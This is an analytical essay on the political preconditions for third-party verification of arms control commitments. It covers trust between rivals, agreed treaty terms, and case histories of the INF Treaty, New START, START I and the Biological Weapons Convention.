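# Political Preconditions for Third-Party Verification of Commitments

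## What third-party verification is and what a political precondition would be

Verification means gathering evidence on whether a party is keeping a commitment and judging compliance from that evidence. In third-party verification, a person or body not bound by the commitment does the checking. For example, an international commission may check that an armed group has given up its weapons, or an outside auditor may examine an AI company. Most of the vocabulary comes from nuclear arms control, where governments have argued over inspection since 1946. Even a verifier with excellent instruments may achieve nothing if the parties have not agreed on what it should look for, where it can go, or what they will do about its findings.

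In a hypothetical case, two rival states, A and B, each promise to destroy 100 missiles within two years.

### The terms

A commitment is a promise definite enough for someone else to tell whether its maker has kept it. Compliance is keeping that promise. If B has destroyed its 100 missiles by the deadline, B has complied, whether or not A can find that out. Krass (1985), in *Verification*, a book written for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), instead used "compliance" for all the activity from the first observation to the final response.

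Monitoring is the part of verification that gathers evidence but does not judge it. Photographing B's missile bases is monitoring. Verification is complete when the verifier decides that the photographs show 94 wrecked missiles and six dummies.

A can do all of this for itself. Its least troublesome tools are national technical means, which monitor the other state from outside its territory, chiefly by satellite. The United States and the Soviet Union relied on these means alone for their strategic arms agreements of 1972, according to *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026). Even satellite monitoring depends on some cooperation. As Krass explained, arms treaties came to include clauses that forbid each side to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately conceal things from them. Where no such clause applies, camouflage is a legitimate defense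 against foreign intelligence. A might also send its own inspectors into B, but this is still verification by a party, since A has signed the same promise and has a military interest in whatever its inspectors happen to see.

A third-party verifier is not bound by the commitment it checks. For example, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a UN-linked body, check what states declare about their nuclear material, but a promise to keep that material out of weapons binds the state that made it, not the agency. Satellite monitoring doesn't require permission, but if A and B hand verification to a neutral commission, both must agree to admit it and then believe what it reports.

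### From promise to response

Whatever the subject, a scheme has to get through six steps.

1. A and B agree the terms. They settle which missiles count, what "destroy" means (crushing the airframe, or only removing the engine?) and by what date. Engineers can advise on how to ruin a missile beyond repair, but the choice is a bargain, and so political.
2. Each side makes a baseline declaration, an opening statement of what it holds and where. Without one, the sight of 100 wrecked missiles tells A very little, since B may have started with 150 or with 400. Compiling the list is technical work. Handing it to a rival is a political decision.
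3. Each side admits the verifier. How many inspectors may come, at what notice, through which gates and with which instruments are nearly all political matters.
4. The verifier collects evidence. It counts, photographs, measures and seals. This is the technical heart of the scheme.
5. Someone judges the evidence. The work is technical to begin with and grows political.
6. The parties respond. They can let a suspected breach pass, ask quietly for an explanation, accuse in public, retaliate or abandon the agreement. These choices are political.

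The fifth step appears technical but becomes political. Krass divided the passage from evidence to response into finer stages. Specialists process the raw data, analyze them, and try to identify whether an event is a violation, and decision makers then evaluate how much it matters. He observed that political sensitivity rises at every stage. People agree fairly easily on what the evidence is, but far less easily on what it means. His example came from SALT II, the US-Soviet treaty of 1979, which forbade a modified missile to differ by more than 5 percent in throw-weight (roughly, the load it can carry). The available methods might detect a change of that size with only about 50 percent confidence, and experts cannot say what a government should do with a finding that uncertain.

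Setting the sensitivity of monitoring instruments involves a similar choice. A more sensitive system catches more violations but also raises more false alarms, so whoever sets the threshold is weighing the danger of missing a breach against the danger of making a false accusation.

A political precondition is a decision, relationship or institution that must be in place before technical checking can give results the parties will act on. For example, if A and B had not agreed on what "destroy" meant, the commission could photograph B's bases for two years and still produce no finding that either was obliged to accept.

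### Why better instruments do not settle the matter

In the third chapter of his book, SIPRI's *The politics of verification*, Krass argued that no technology, however good, could eliminate the political part of verification. The problem centers on "adequacy" and "trust", and he held that both are subjective and that no instrument can change this.

The first question is how much verification is adequate. Suppose B could hide missiles at any one of 50 depots, and inspectors who visit the right depot will always find them. Ten visits to depots chosen at random give a 20 percent chance of discovery, 15 visits give 30 percent and 45 give 90 percent. A and B can calculate these odds but still have to decide how many visits to write into the treaty. Krass met the same difficulty with underground nuclear tests. Seismologists can calculate how likely a network of stations is to detect an explosion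 of a given size. A government that wants assurance may demand a 90 percent chance of detection, while 30 percent might be enough to deter a cheater. Krass found no objective way to choose, since the answer depends on how hostile the parties are and what each thinks a successful breach would be worth.

The choice also has to be defensible in public. One proposal of the period for ending the production of nuclear explosive material called verification adequate if it could reliably detect secret production above about 1 percent of the US stockpile a year. One percent of that stockpile was enough for at least 1,000 weapons, so the standard was looser than it sounds. Harold Brown, a former US defense secretary, remarked that a president who called this adequate would probably find himself on the front page of the *New York Times*.

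The SIPRI chapter, following an earlier analyst, divides American opinion on the question into three schools. The "substantive" school worries only about violations large enough to matter militarily. The "legalistic" school counts every violation, because its members think that overlooking small breaches invites large ones. The "metaphysical" school treats the absence of evidence as a sign of good hiding and asks B to prove that it is not cheating anywhere, which no amount of evidence can do. Krass favored the substantive standard as the only one that does not overload the system. But his preference depends on the doctrine that a small lead in nuclear weapons brings little political advantage. Many American strategists rejected both that doctrine and his standard.

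Trust is also hard to measure because the same evidence leaves people with different levels of confidence, depending on what they believed beforehand. Suppose inspectors make ten random visits to the 50 depots and find nothing. If A initially saw a 10 percent chance that B was hiding missiles at one of the depots, A should now put the chance at about 8 percent. If A started at 90 percent, the chance falls only to about 88 percent, and even 45 clean visits would leave it at 47 percent. Krass described the same effect in a scheme for counting mobile missiles, where one set of observations could statistically "confirm" both honesty and cheating. He concluded that evidence of compliance builds confidence only where some willingness to be convinced already exists, and that this willingness must ultimately come from a sense of shared danger.

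This seems right about the early visits but overstated as a general rule. Fifty clean visits would satisfy even the suspicious A if A accepted the list of 50 depots as complete. Once A starts to wonder whether there is a fifty-first, the inspectors cannot help, and the parties are again disputing the baseline declaration.

### The trust puzzle

There is an argument that the whole enterprise is hopeless. It runs as follows.

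1. Parties who trust each other do not need verification.
2. Parties who do not trust each other will not admit a verifier.
3. Any two parties either trust each other or do not.
4. So verification is always either unnecessary or impossible.

The strategist Colin Gray made a similar argument in *House of Cards* (1992). His "Arms Control Paradox" holds that the more motivated nations are to fight one another, the less interest they have in serious limits on arms. The book's jacket uses the columnist George Will's words to say that agreements must therefore be "either impossible or unimportant". Sibylle Bauer paraphrased the position as holding that arms control is impossible when needed and unnecessary when possible. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, reported a similar saying of Gray's, that arms control works best when needed least. He gave as an example that the United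 States does not need such agreements with Britain or France and cannot get worthwhile ones from its adversaries.

Gray's paradox concerns whether rivals want limits at all, while the trust puzzle is the claim that rivals who do want limits still won't let anyone check compliance. A reply to one may not answer the other.

*Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* restates an old answer to Gray, that potential enemies can have strong reasons to cooperate on military policy, even though common sense expects their sharpest conflict there. Two states that detest each other may both prefer not to be destroyed. The skeptics' own evidence also fits poorly with the word "impossible". *Enduring Arms Control Myths* (Dodge, 2026) follows American arms control from the naval treaties of the 1920s to the recent past and finds that hostile states do sign agreements, then ignore them when they become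 inconvenient. Keith Payne's foreword adds that Washington is usually reluctant to confront violators, for fear of damaging the arms control process. If they are right, hostile parties can at least sign agreements, and the trouble lies in compliance and the response to violations.

The trust puzzle's opening premise is shaky, because leaders who trust each other may still need evidence to show a legislature or an army that doesn't trust the other side. Krass asked whether the Soviet Union was demonstrating its compliance to the US president or to the US Senate. *Politics of verification*, an article in the *World Policy Journal*, ranked the effect on public confidence as the most significant political aspect of verification, since nearly all the relevant information is secret and citizens have little else to go on. The puzzle also assumes that parties either trust each other or don't, which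 is false if trust comes in degrees.

The weakest premise seems to be that distrustful parties will refuse a verifier. It conflates distrust of the other party with reluctance to admit inspectors. If A doubts that B will keep its promise, A has a reason to want inspectors in B. A is reluctant to admit inspectors itself when it expects harm from what they may learn beyond whether it is complying, such as where its remaining missiles are and how to hit them. Where that expected harm is small, or the parties can reduce it, A can deeply distrust B and still admit a commission, and its distrust is even a reason to do so. Whether real adversaries behave this way is an empirical question.

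### Four roles a condition can play

People often use "precondition" for things that are helpful but not necessary. A condition such as trust, or an agreed rule about breaches, can relate to verification in any of four ways.

| Role | In the missile example | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary at the start | No inspector enters B without it, though it may lapse once inspections are running | A scheme that began without it |
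| Helpful | Inspections begin sooner or run more smoothly with it, but can do without it | Schemes with it fare no better than schemes without it |
| Produced by verification | It appears only after the inspectors have been at work for a while | It was fully present before the first inspection |
| Necessary throughout | If it lapses in month 18, the checking stops or the parties cease to act on the findings | A scheme that kept working after it lapsed |

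A condition is strictly a precondition only if it is necessary at the start or throughout. A word like "trust" can refer to both a precondition and a result of verification. The first inspection might require a little trust, while greater trust comes only from years of inspections that find no violations. Verification can therefore both "require trust" and "build trust", but either statement is unclear unless it specifies how much trust and at what stage.

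The difference between a starting condition and a lasting one matters in practice because negotiators focus mostly on the start. Mayhew and colleagues concluded from US-Russian projects on surplus weapons material that advanced verification depends on sustained funding and sustained political and technical alignment. One of those projects, with the IAEA as the outside verifier, developed a way for inspectors to confirm key characteristics of the material without learning secret details. It then stalled, partly because it lost political momentum.

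### What the record leaves out

Looking for what successful agreements had in common is an unreliable way to find out which conditions are necessary, because successes are over-represented in the historical record. A signed treaty leaves a text, inspection reports and memoirs. A negotiation that collapsed in its second week may leave only a few cables, and an agreement that nobody proposed, because everyone knew the other side would never open its bases, leaves no record at all. Successful agreements also tend to concern things that were easy to check, which makes access look easier to grant than it is.

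A single successful scheme that began without a supposed precondition is enough to show that the condition was not necessary. Finding a feature in every success proves much less, because the failures may have shared it too. Checking this requires studying the failures, which are the least documented cases.

Even when a failed negotiation left a record, the recorded reason for the failure may be false. Krass noted in 1985 that three major agreements, on nuclear tests, chemical weapons and forces in Europe, remained unsigned, and that the most common reason given, almost always by Western states, was inadequate verifiability. Yet the SIPRI chapter warned that governments also use verification as a respectable excuse for refusing limits they do not want. According to the chief US negotiator in the talks of 1969 to 1972, President Nixon told his delegation to demand on-site inspection if Moscow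 proposed a ban on multiple-warhead missiles, though he must have known that the demand was unlikely to succeed. An analyst who took such an excuse at face value would attribute the failure to a dispute over access when the government had not wanted an agreement.

The result of the count also depends on when it is made. Two of the three agreements on Krass's list, the chemical weapons ban and the test ban, opened for signature in 1993 and 1996. A researcher who surveyed the field in 1985 would have classified both as agreements that verification had made impossible. The test ban is still hard to classify. Much of its monitoring network operates today, but Mayhew and colleagues point out that the treaty has never entered into force, so its on-site inspections cannot begin.

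## Trust between the parties: how much is needed before inspection begins

Writers on arms control often mention trust but rarely define it. A government deciding whether to sign a verified agreement relies on at least three different beliefs that are called trust, and it may hold one firmly while lacking another. Whether trust must come before inspection depends on which belief is meant and how strong it has to be.

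### Three beliefs called trust

Take again the rival states A and B, each of which has promised to destroy 100 missiles. A may believe that B means to comply. It may also believe that B will not use the inspection to spy on A's bases. If a neutral commission does the inspecting, A must also believe that the commission can find a breach, will report it honestly and will keep A's secrets.

More inspections ease doubts about B's intentions but increase the fear of abuse. They are of little use if A thinks the commission is incompetent or controlled by B.

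The earliest nuclear disarmament talks ran into this difficulty. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch presented the American plan, which required an international authority to have working controls before the United States gave up the right to make bombs. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning the weapons first and working out how to verify the ban afterwards. Krass, in his SIPRI chapter, saw little reason to doubt that both sides were sincere. Washington doubted that the Soviets would comply and considered a promise to disarm empty without assured control. Moscow suspected that inspectors would do more than inspect, and regarded inspection without disarmament as espionage. Each American demand for stricter control, meant to ensure Soviet compliance, therefore increased Soviet fears of spying.

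The fear that inspection will be abused can be reasonable. President Eisenhower's "Open Skies" proposal of 1955 would have let the United States and the Soviet Union fly reconnaissance aircraft freely over each other's territory. Senior American officials feared a surprise attack, and the flights might have reassured them. But as Krass pointed out, the United States had the weapons for a first strike on Soviet nuclear forces and lacked good information on where to aim them, which the flights would have supplied. Moscow refused the proposal, but this is very weak evidence about whether it would have kept a limit on missiles.

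Trust is also different from trustworthiness. Trust is A's belief that B would keep its promise, while trustworthiness is whether B actually would. A can trust a party that will cheat, or reject a treaty with a rival that would have complied fully. Verification can affect both trust and trustworthiness, because inspectors' reports change what A believes and the risk of being caught changes what B does.

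### A worked illustration

Some invented numbers illustrate how much trust a signature takes. Suppose A gains 4 if it signs and B complies. If B cheats and nobody notices, A loses 10, because it has disarmed alone. If the inspectors catch B, A loses only 2, since it can rearm in time. Refusing to sign brings A nothing either way. Let d be the probability that the inspectors detect cheating. A's expected loss from a cheating B is then

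L = 10(1 − d) + 2d.

If A thinks B will comply with probability p, signing is worth 4p − L(1 − p) to A, which is positive when p is above L/(4 + L). Without inspection, A should sign only if it thinks compliance is at least 71 percent likely. That threshold falls to 47 percent with inspectors who catch four breaches in five, and to 33 percent with inspectors who catch every breach.

Verification therefore reduces the trust A needs but does not eliminate the need for it, because cheating harms A even when B is certain to be caught. At d = 0.8, signing can still be the better choice for A even if A thinks B is slightly more likely to cheat than to comply, a possibility the trust puzzle left out.

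Suppose B gains 2 by complying and 5 by cheating undetected, but loses 5 if caught because A punishes it. If the probability of detection is d, cheating is worth 5(1 − d) − 5d on average, which is less than 2 when d is above 0.3. If getting caught only deprives B of its gain, cheating is worth 5(1 − d), and d has to be above 0.6 for complying to be the better choice.

| Chance of detection, d | A's expected loss if B cheats | Chance of compliance A needs | B's payoff from cheating, with a penalty | B's payoff from cheating, without one |
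|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 71% | 5 | 5 |
| 0.3 | 7.6 | 66% | 2 | 3.5 |
| 0.6 | 5.2 | 57% | −1 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 3.6 | 47% | −3 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 33% | −5 | 0 |

Complying brings B 2, so B can be trusted to comply whenever its expected payoff from cheating is below 2. Detection can therefore give A a reason to trust B. If A knows B's payoffs and knows that d is 0.8, it can count on compliance without thinking well of B. This holds only if a breach brings some response. If A does nothing and B keeps its 5, B will cheat even in front of the inspectors.

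The other two beliefs fit into the same calculation. Suppose A thinks there is only a 75 percent chance that the commission is competent and honest, and that otherwise it will find nothing. A nominal d of 0.8 is then effectively 0.6, and the trust A needs in B rises from 47 to 57 percent. Fear of abuse acts differently, because A bears the loss from granting access whether or not B complies. If A expects to lose 2 through what the inspectors learn, the trust it needs at d = 0.8 rises to 74 percent, more than it would need without inspection. If it expects to lose 4, it has nothing to gain from signing even when it is certain that B will comply.

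In practice A will not know B's payoffs. Suppose B may be either the ordinary rival just described or a determined one that stands to gain 50 from an undetected breach. At d = 0.8 the determined B expects 6 from cheating and cheats, while the ordinary B complies. A should therefore agree only if it believes there is at least a 47 percent chance that B is the ordinary kind. At d = 0.2 both kinds cheat, so A should refuse whatever it believes about B.

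### Whether trust or distrust comes first

Christopher Ford, who worked on arms control in two Republican administrations, argued in *Wellen and Ford* (2010) that distrust is the reason for verification. He reasoned that nobody would worry much about the other party's weapons, or need arms control, if its intentions were good, but that if it wishes us ill, we have to be very sure that it complies. *The Practices of Strategic Arms Control Negotiations*, a doctoral thesis by Alecsandru (2020), calls this the "inverse" approach, since less trust leads to a demand for more intrusive verification, and describes it as the dominant American approach during the Cold War. The negotiating record that Krass cited fits that description, since 20 of 22 American verification proposals and 6 of 9 Soviet ones included intrusive monitoring, though both governments made some of their proposals expecting a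 refusal.

Ford's account explains well why A asks for inspectors, but it does not explain why B lets them in, and B's consent is usually what is missing.

The opposing view, which Alecsandru calls "trust first", holds that verification relies heavily on existing trust. She cites James Lebovic's *Flawed Logics* (2013), a history of American nuclear negotiations from Truman to Obama. It found that both hawks and doves accepted ambiguities in the agreements they concluded, and that their perceptions of Moscow's trustworthiness shaped the terms significantly. This is plausible, since no treaty removes every doubt and somebody has to tolerate what remains. But the claim easily becomes circular. If the main evidence that a president trusted Moscow is that he signed, then no signed treaty can count against the claim. To test it, a historian needs evidence of trust from before the signature and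 some idea of how much trust was needed, since a threshold of 47 percent is far from what most people mean by trust.

A third group of writers holds that the parties build trust while they negotiate. Andrew Kydd, in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), defined a trustworthy state as one that would rather return cooperation than exploit it, and trust as the belief that the other side is trustworthy. A state can strengthen this belief by sending a costly signal, a gesture that a trustworthy state would be willing to make and an untrustworthy one would probably avoid. For example, B might destroy 40 missiles before any treaty exists. Suppose A initially sees a 40 percent chance that B is the ordinary rival, which is too low for A to sign at d = 0.8. If every ordinary B would make the gesture and only half of determined ones would, seeing it should raise A's estimate to 57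 percent, which is enough for A to sign.

Nicholas Wheeler's *Trusting Enemies* (2018) contains the best objection to this. A suspicious government discounts conciliatory gestures. If A thinks that 90 percent of determined cheats would also destroy 40 missiles as a trick, the same gesture raises its confidence that the other side intends to comply only from 40 to 43 percent. Wheeler argues that leaders can overcome this suspicion by meeting face to face and developing personal trust, which lets them interpret each other's signals correctly. His main example of success is the relationship between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev. But leaders leave office, and the people who must live with the agreement never met the other side. It is also hard to show that Reagan and Gorbachev's friendship came before their shared interest.

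Alecsandru, whose doctorate Wheeler supervised, shifted the argument from the leaders' feelings to their conduct. Her "diplomacy of trusting" is a process in which the trusting and trusted parties create trust together, and through which negotiators arrive at particular verification provisions. She faulted an earlier chapter by Wheeler and colleagues for looking only at Gorbachev's view of Reagan and neglecting what Reagan did to earn it. She applied the idea to SALT II, the 2002 Moscow Treaty (SORT), and the 2010 New START treaty.

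SALT II shows one limit of her approach. Any trust the negotiators built did not extend to the US Senate, where members of both parties doubted that the treaty could be verified. The Soviet Union then invaded Afghanistan, and the Senate never ratified the treaty.

SORT is a harder case for Alecsandru, because it can be explained well with very little trust. The treaty had no verification measures of its own. Her chapter on it emphasizes the first meeting of George W. Bush and Vladimir Putin and the attacks of September 11, 2001. Ford argued that both governments already wanted the cuts. Washington had decided to go down to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed warheads whatever Russia did, so it did not need to know whether Russia was complying before it complied itself. The older START inspections, still running, also gave an indirect view of Russian warhead numbers. In terms of the illustration,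 A would have gained by carrying out its side whether or not B did. Both accounts fit a treaty without inspectors, so to prefer Alecsandru's, one would want evidence that Bush would have insisted on inspections from a Russian leader he liked less.

### The INF Treaty: inspection amid mistrust

Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty on December 8, 1987. It banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers and allowed more intrusive inspection than any earlier treaty between the two countries.

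Most Americans doubted that Moscow would comply. *The Verification Issue* (Dewey 1987), a Heritage Foundation paper published less than four months before the INF Treaty was signed, cited one poll in which 65 percent did not trust the Soviet Union to keep its word and another in which 81 percent thought it had not lived up to SALT II. One reason for doubt was a radar the Soviet Union was building near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, which the United States called a breach of the 1972 treaty on missile defenses. By Dewey's account, the work went unnoticed for about 18 months because American intelligence did not know to look there. He expected that the INF provisions would probably not be verifiable with confidence.

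The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty entered into force in June 1988. Within three years the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Each side could make 20 short-notice inspections a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five, or 185 in all. Inspectors also continuously monitored one missile plant in each country. The inspections ended on schedule in 2001. The treaty lasted until August 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of deploying a forbidden cruise missile.

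The parties therefore didn't need general confidence in each other's compliance at the start, partly because the terms made cheating easier to spot. Dewey noted that if the United States counted 440 launchers for the Soviet SS-20 missile and there were actually 800, a 50 percent cut would leave 400 where Washington expected 220. Under a total ban, a single missile in the wrong place is a breach. The ban didn't help with hidden missiles, but it removed many disputes about numbers.

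The treaty also gives some support to Kydd. Moscow agreed to destroy more than twice as many missiles as Washington and to admit foreign inspectors to its bases, terms that a government planning to cheat would have had good reason to avoid. Yet Dewey's paper shows how a suspicious observer could discount such signals. He warned that Soviet statements in favor of on-site inspection were propaganda and that nothing at the Geneva talks had yet borne them out. Many of his readers would not believe in the inspections until they saw them, so only verification could give them confidence in Soviet compliance.

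This case still partly supports the "trust first" school. The chapter by Wheeler and colleagues that Alecsandru criticized concerns Gorbachev, who was accepting vulnerability and had to believe that Reagan would not exploit it. American opinion polls are not evidence about that belief. Washington mainly doubted that the Soviets would comply, while Moscow worried mainly about what the Americans would do with their access and their advantage. If that is right, the two schools have mostly been studying different beliefs held by different governments.

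Washington had some fear of access too. It had demanded inspection for decades but became more careful once Moscow was likely to accept it. Krass recalled William Colby, a former head of the CIA, doubting that the aircraft maker Lockheed would enjoy having Soviet colonels walk through its secret workshops. In August 1987, with an agreement in sight, the Reagan administration dropped its demand for continuous monitoring of missile plants and cut its list of sites for short-notice visits to a handful chosen in advance. The final treaty restored some of the monitoring.

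### New START: how inspections stopped

New START shows what can happen to trust after years of inspections. Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed it on April 8, 2010, four months after the 1991 START treaty expired. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2018), the Senate approved it by 71 votes to 26, and it entered into force on February 5, 2011. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed launchers.

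New START allowed each side to inspect the other 18 times a year. Both used the full allowance in 2011, according to the State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update*, and by the following year they had exchanged more than 2,300 notifications about their forces. Over the nine treaty years before the pandemic, each side was allowed 162 inspections in total. If inspection builds trust, the treaty should have built a good deal of it. Greg Thielmann of the Arms Control Association had said that fifteen years of implementing the earlier START treaty raised "mutual understanding and trust".

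The United States and Russia paused New START inspections in March 2020 because of the coronavirus, not because of distrust. In February 2021 Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin extended the treaty by five years, two days before it was due to expire. From mid-2021 the two sides discussed resuming inspections but could not agree, according to Arms Control Today's *Russia Suspends New START*. The commission that oversaw the treaty last met in October 2021, as AP's *U.S. accuses Russia of endangering nuclear arms treaty by denying inspections* (2023) reported.

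In August 2022, six months after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia formally barred inspectors from its sites, complaining that its own inspectors could not reach American sites on equal terms. The United States answered that they could take commercial flights and, according to the Arms Control Association's *Understanding the Dispute Over New START*, accused Moscow of misusing a clause that allowed it to exempt facilities from inspection. In February 2023, Putin announced that Russia was suspending New START. The Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* dates the formal notice to February 28. Russia stopped sending data and notifications, and the United States responded by doing the same.

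Putin's conditions for returning to New START were an end to American support for Ukraine and the inclusion of Britain and France in arms control talks. Neither concerned whether the United States was keeping to its warhead limit. In the speech announcing the suspension, he did raise the fear that inspections would be abused, saying that the West had helped Ukraine attack Russian strategic bomber bases with drones and now wanted to inspect such bases.

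Russia seems to have mostly kept complying. In its *2024 New START Treaty Implementation Report* (2025), the U.S. State Department could not certify Russia's compliance as of the end of 2024. But the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes successive assessments in which the United States found no large-scale activity above the limits, and one in which it judged that Russia may have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number for parts of 2024. The United States made that last judgment by national technical means, with no inspectors in Russia. Apparently Russia either had little to gain from a large breach or feared American satellites enough to avoid one.

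Nine years of New START inspections did not produce the kind of trust that would have protected the inspections themselves. Krass wrote in 1985 that political shifts elsewhere were far more likely to change attitudes to verification than the reverse, and the treaty's history fits his prediction closely. Inspectors can show that a missile carries four warheads, but not that their own government won't help someone attack the base.

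Inspection doesn't seem to require friendly relations. When Gorbachev accepted American inspectors in 1987, the United States was arming the guerrillas who were killing Soviet soldiers in Afghanistan. Putin had a similar grievance and made it a reason to stop inspections. One difference between the cases is the drone attacks on strategic bases. Another is that Gorbachev badly wanted an agreement, while Putin may have judged the treaty more useful as leverage over Ukraine. These cases suggest that inspection lasts only while each government believes that access won't be used against it and remains interested in the bargain.

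### What has replaced New START

In September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to keep to New START's numerical limits for a year after the treaty expired, without verification. Donald Trump told a reporter it sounded like a good idea, but his government never formally replied. The treaty expired on February 5, 2026. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reported that Trump called the same day for a "new, improved, and modernized" treaty. Six days later Sergey Lavrov, the Russian foreign minister, told parliament that Russia would stay within the old limits for as long as the United States did.

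No binding limit has followed. A few Cold War agreements on avoiding accidental nuclear war remain in force, including one from 1971, but according to Kommersant's *Садитесь, тройка!* they do not cap the arsenals. RIA Novosti's *У России и США нет диалога по контролю над вооружениями, заявил Рябков* (2026) reports that Russian deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov said on October 20 that Russia and the United States had no arms control dialogue beyond occasional meetings on the sidelines of other events.

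The leaders of China, Russia and the United States then met in Shenzhen on November 19. In their joint statement, printed in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), they affirmed that a nuclear war must never be fought and promised dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'* noted that the statement set no deadline or negotiating format and made no commitment to a treaty.

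Each of the three governments wants something different settled first. Washington wants China included in any new agreement. According to Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*, China has more than 600 warheads, while the other two have over 5,000 each, and it wants them to make deep cuts before it accepts limits. Two days before the summit, Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said that arms control was first of all a matter for Russia and the United States (RIA Novosti, *Контроль над вооружениями должен обсуждаться Россией и США, заявил Песков*, 2026). Ryabkov had said in February that even a dialogue on strategic stability would need far-reaching changes in American policy toward Russia as a whole. These are all political conditions for talking, and none concerns how to inspect.

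The Federation of American Scientists considers it implausible that American, Russian or Chinese inspectors will visit each other's territory in the near future. One of its writers has proposed that the states instead count launchers and bombers with national or commercial satellites. This would avoid most of the fear about inspectors on the ground, but satellite images can't show how many warheads a missile carries. Ford joked that he could hide a warhead in an oil barrel in his driveway without a satellite detecting it. The parties would therefore have to limit launchers alone, or accept a warhead limit whose violations are much less likely to be detected, which would require more trust.

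## Agreed terms: what was promised, what is counted and what is a breach

Governments have to decide whether they are limiting launchers or warheads before an inspector can check compliance. "Agreed terms" covers five such choices: the obligation, the object it applies to, the baseline declaration, the permitted methods of checking, and the standard of evidence for a breach.

### How a correct measurement can be useless

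Even if the commission checking A and B never makes a mistake, a gap in any of the five parts can make its findings worthless.

1. The obligation is what each party must do. If the treaty doesn't define "destroy" and B only takes out the engines, A can cite the commission's correct report as proof of a breach and B can cite it as proof of compliance.
2. The object is the thing that the obligation covers. B stores some missiles in pieces, and the inspectors find 60 first stages, 80 second stages and 40 nose sections. B has 40, 60 or 80 missiles, depending on which piece counts as one.
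3. The baseline declaration is B's opening list. Without it, a count of 40 missiles at a depot is just a number. A list can also be correct without being complete, when every missile on it exists but B has others.
4. The permitted methods are what the verifier may do to gather evidence. An inspector's radiation detector shows that a crate marked "spare parts" holds a warhead, but A and B had agreed only to visual inspection. The reading is right, yet B can refuse to discuss it and accuse the inspector of spying.
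5. The standard for a breach is how strong the evidence must be and how large a departure matters. On the last day the commission finds 99 wrecked missiles and one with its engine intact. That could be a foreman's mistake or a violation that frees A from its own promise, and no recount will show which.

The parts also depend on one another. If the first stage counts as the missile, B's list has to cover first stages, and the inspectors need the right to enter any building big enough to hold one.

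### START I

The United States and the Soviet Union tried to settle nearly all of this in advance in the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), signed in 1991. It limited each side to 1,600 deployed missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads. Its inspection protocol alone runs to 74 pages, according to Mayhew and colleagues. In *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions*, Ifft (2014) reported that START I had 124 defined terms and New START had 90.

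Ifft, who had been deputy US negotiator for START, recalled that defining "missile" proved harder than many would have expected. The negotiators sorted missiles into three classes, by how their owners maintained, stored and transported them, and wrote a separate definition for each. For missiles kept in separate stages, the first stage counted as the missile, which would have settled the argument about B's 40, 60 or 80.

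Ifft advises dividing verification by the stages of a weapon's life. A mobile missile under START I illustrates this. It left the Soviet factory at Votkinsk through a gate that American inspectors watched permanently, and it carried a serial number that inspectors could record. The Soviet side had already given the number, type and location of its weapons in an initial data exchange. It updated this data regularly and sent a notification when an accountable missile moved. Inspectors could visit a base at short notice and compare the missiles there with the latest data. When the missile reached the end of its life, its owner destroyed it by a procedure the treaty described in detail.

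Inspectors checked only some of the data. Mayhew and colleagues explain that the aim was an acceptable probability of catching an inaccuracy, and that the different kinds of check supported one another. Even so, Ifft reports over 1,100 inspections for START I, and over 100,000 inspections of road vehicles at Votkinsk during the 21 years of monitoring there under the INF Treaty and START I.

START I left the fifth part the most open. Ifft separates technical violations, such as a late report or an officer's error in the field, from what the law of treaties calls a material breach, which affects the treaty's "object and purpose". No definition can sort every case into one or the other. START I left the two governments and a joint commission to judge which kind a violation was.

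The definitions were probably only part of the reason START I succeeded. Relations between the two countries were better in the 1990s than before or since, and missiles are large, hard to hide and hard to mistake for something else. Warheads would be harder to count. Ifft suggests counting the "pit", the nuclear core, along with another sealed component, but then asks whether it matters if high explosives are attached, and what would count in a simple gun-type uranium bomb. Under START, inspectors had to confirm that an object was not a nuclear weapon when its owner said it wasn't, but to count warheads in storage they would have to confirm that an object was a nuclear weapon and not just a piece of radioactive material.

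### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has an obligation but almost none of the other parts. Its members promise never to develop, produce or stockpile microbes and toxins of types and in quantities "that have no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The ban depends on purpose, which an inspector can't see. A laboratory that grows anthrax to test a vaccine may use the same strain and fermenter as one that grows it for a weapon. Counting stocks helps less than it does with missiles, because a laboratory can quickly grow a large quantity from a single vial. A ban on a fixed list of microbes would be easier to check, but a government could evade it by working on one that wasn't on the list.

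From 1995 to 2001, negotiators in Geneva tried to supply the missing parts in a protocol. Because a weapon was hard to define, they specified kinds of facilities instead. A compromise text that their chairman, Tibor Tóth, circulated in 2001 would have required each member to declare its biodefense programs and certain other facilities, including laboratories with the highest level of containment and plants that make vaccines. A new international organization would have visited some declared sites, chosen at random, and members could have asked it to investigate a suspected breach.

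On July 25, 2001, the American delegate, Donald Mahley, rejected the text. He argued that it would do little to improve anyone's ability to verify compliance, and that it would put biodefense secrets and companies' confidential information at risk. His first objection, which concerns the terms, is strong. Inspectors at a declared vaccine plant would find fermenters and people who know how to grow microbes, both of which belong there, and a government with a secret weapons program would be unlikely to declare it.

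Supporters of the protocol answered that once members had declared their sites, any undeclared site would be suspicious in itself. That's true, but someone has to find the undeclared site first. Ifft notes that the Soviet Union's illegal anthrax production came to light through a leak that killed people living nearby.

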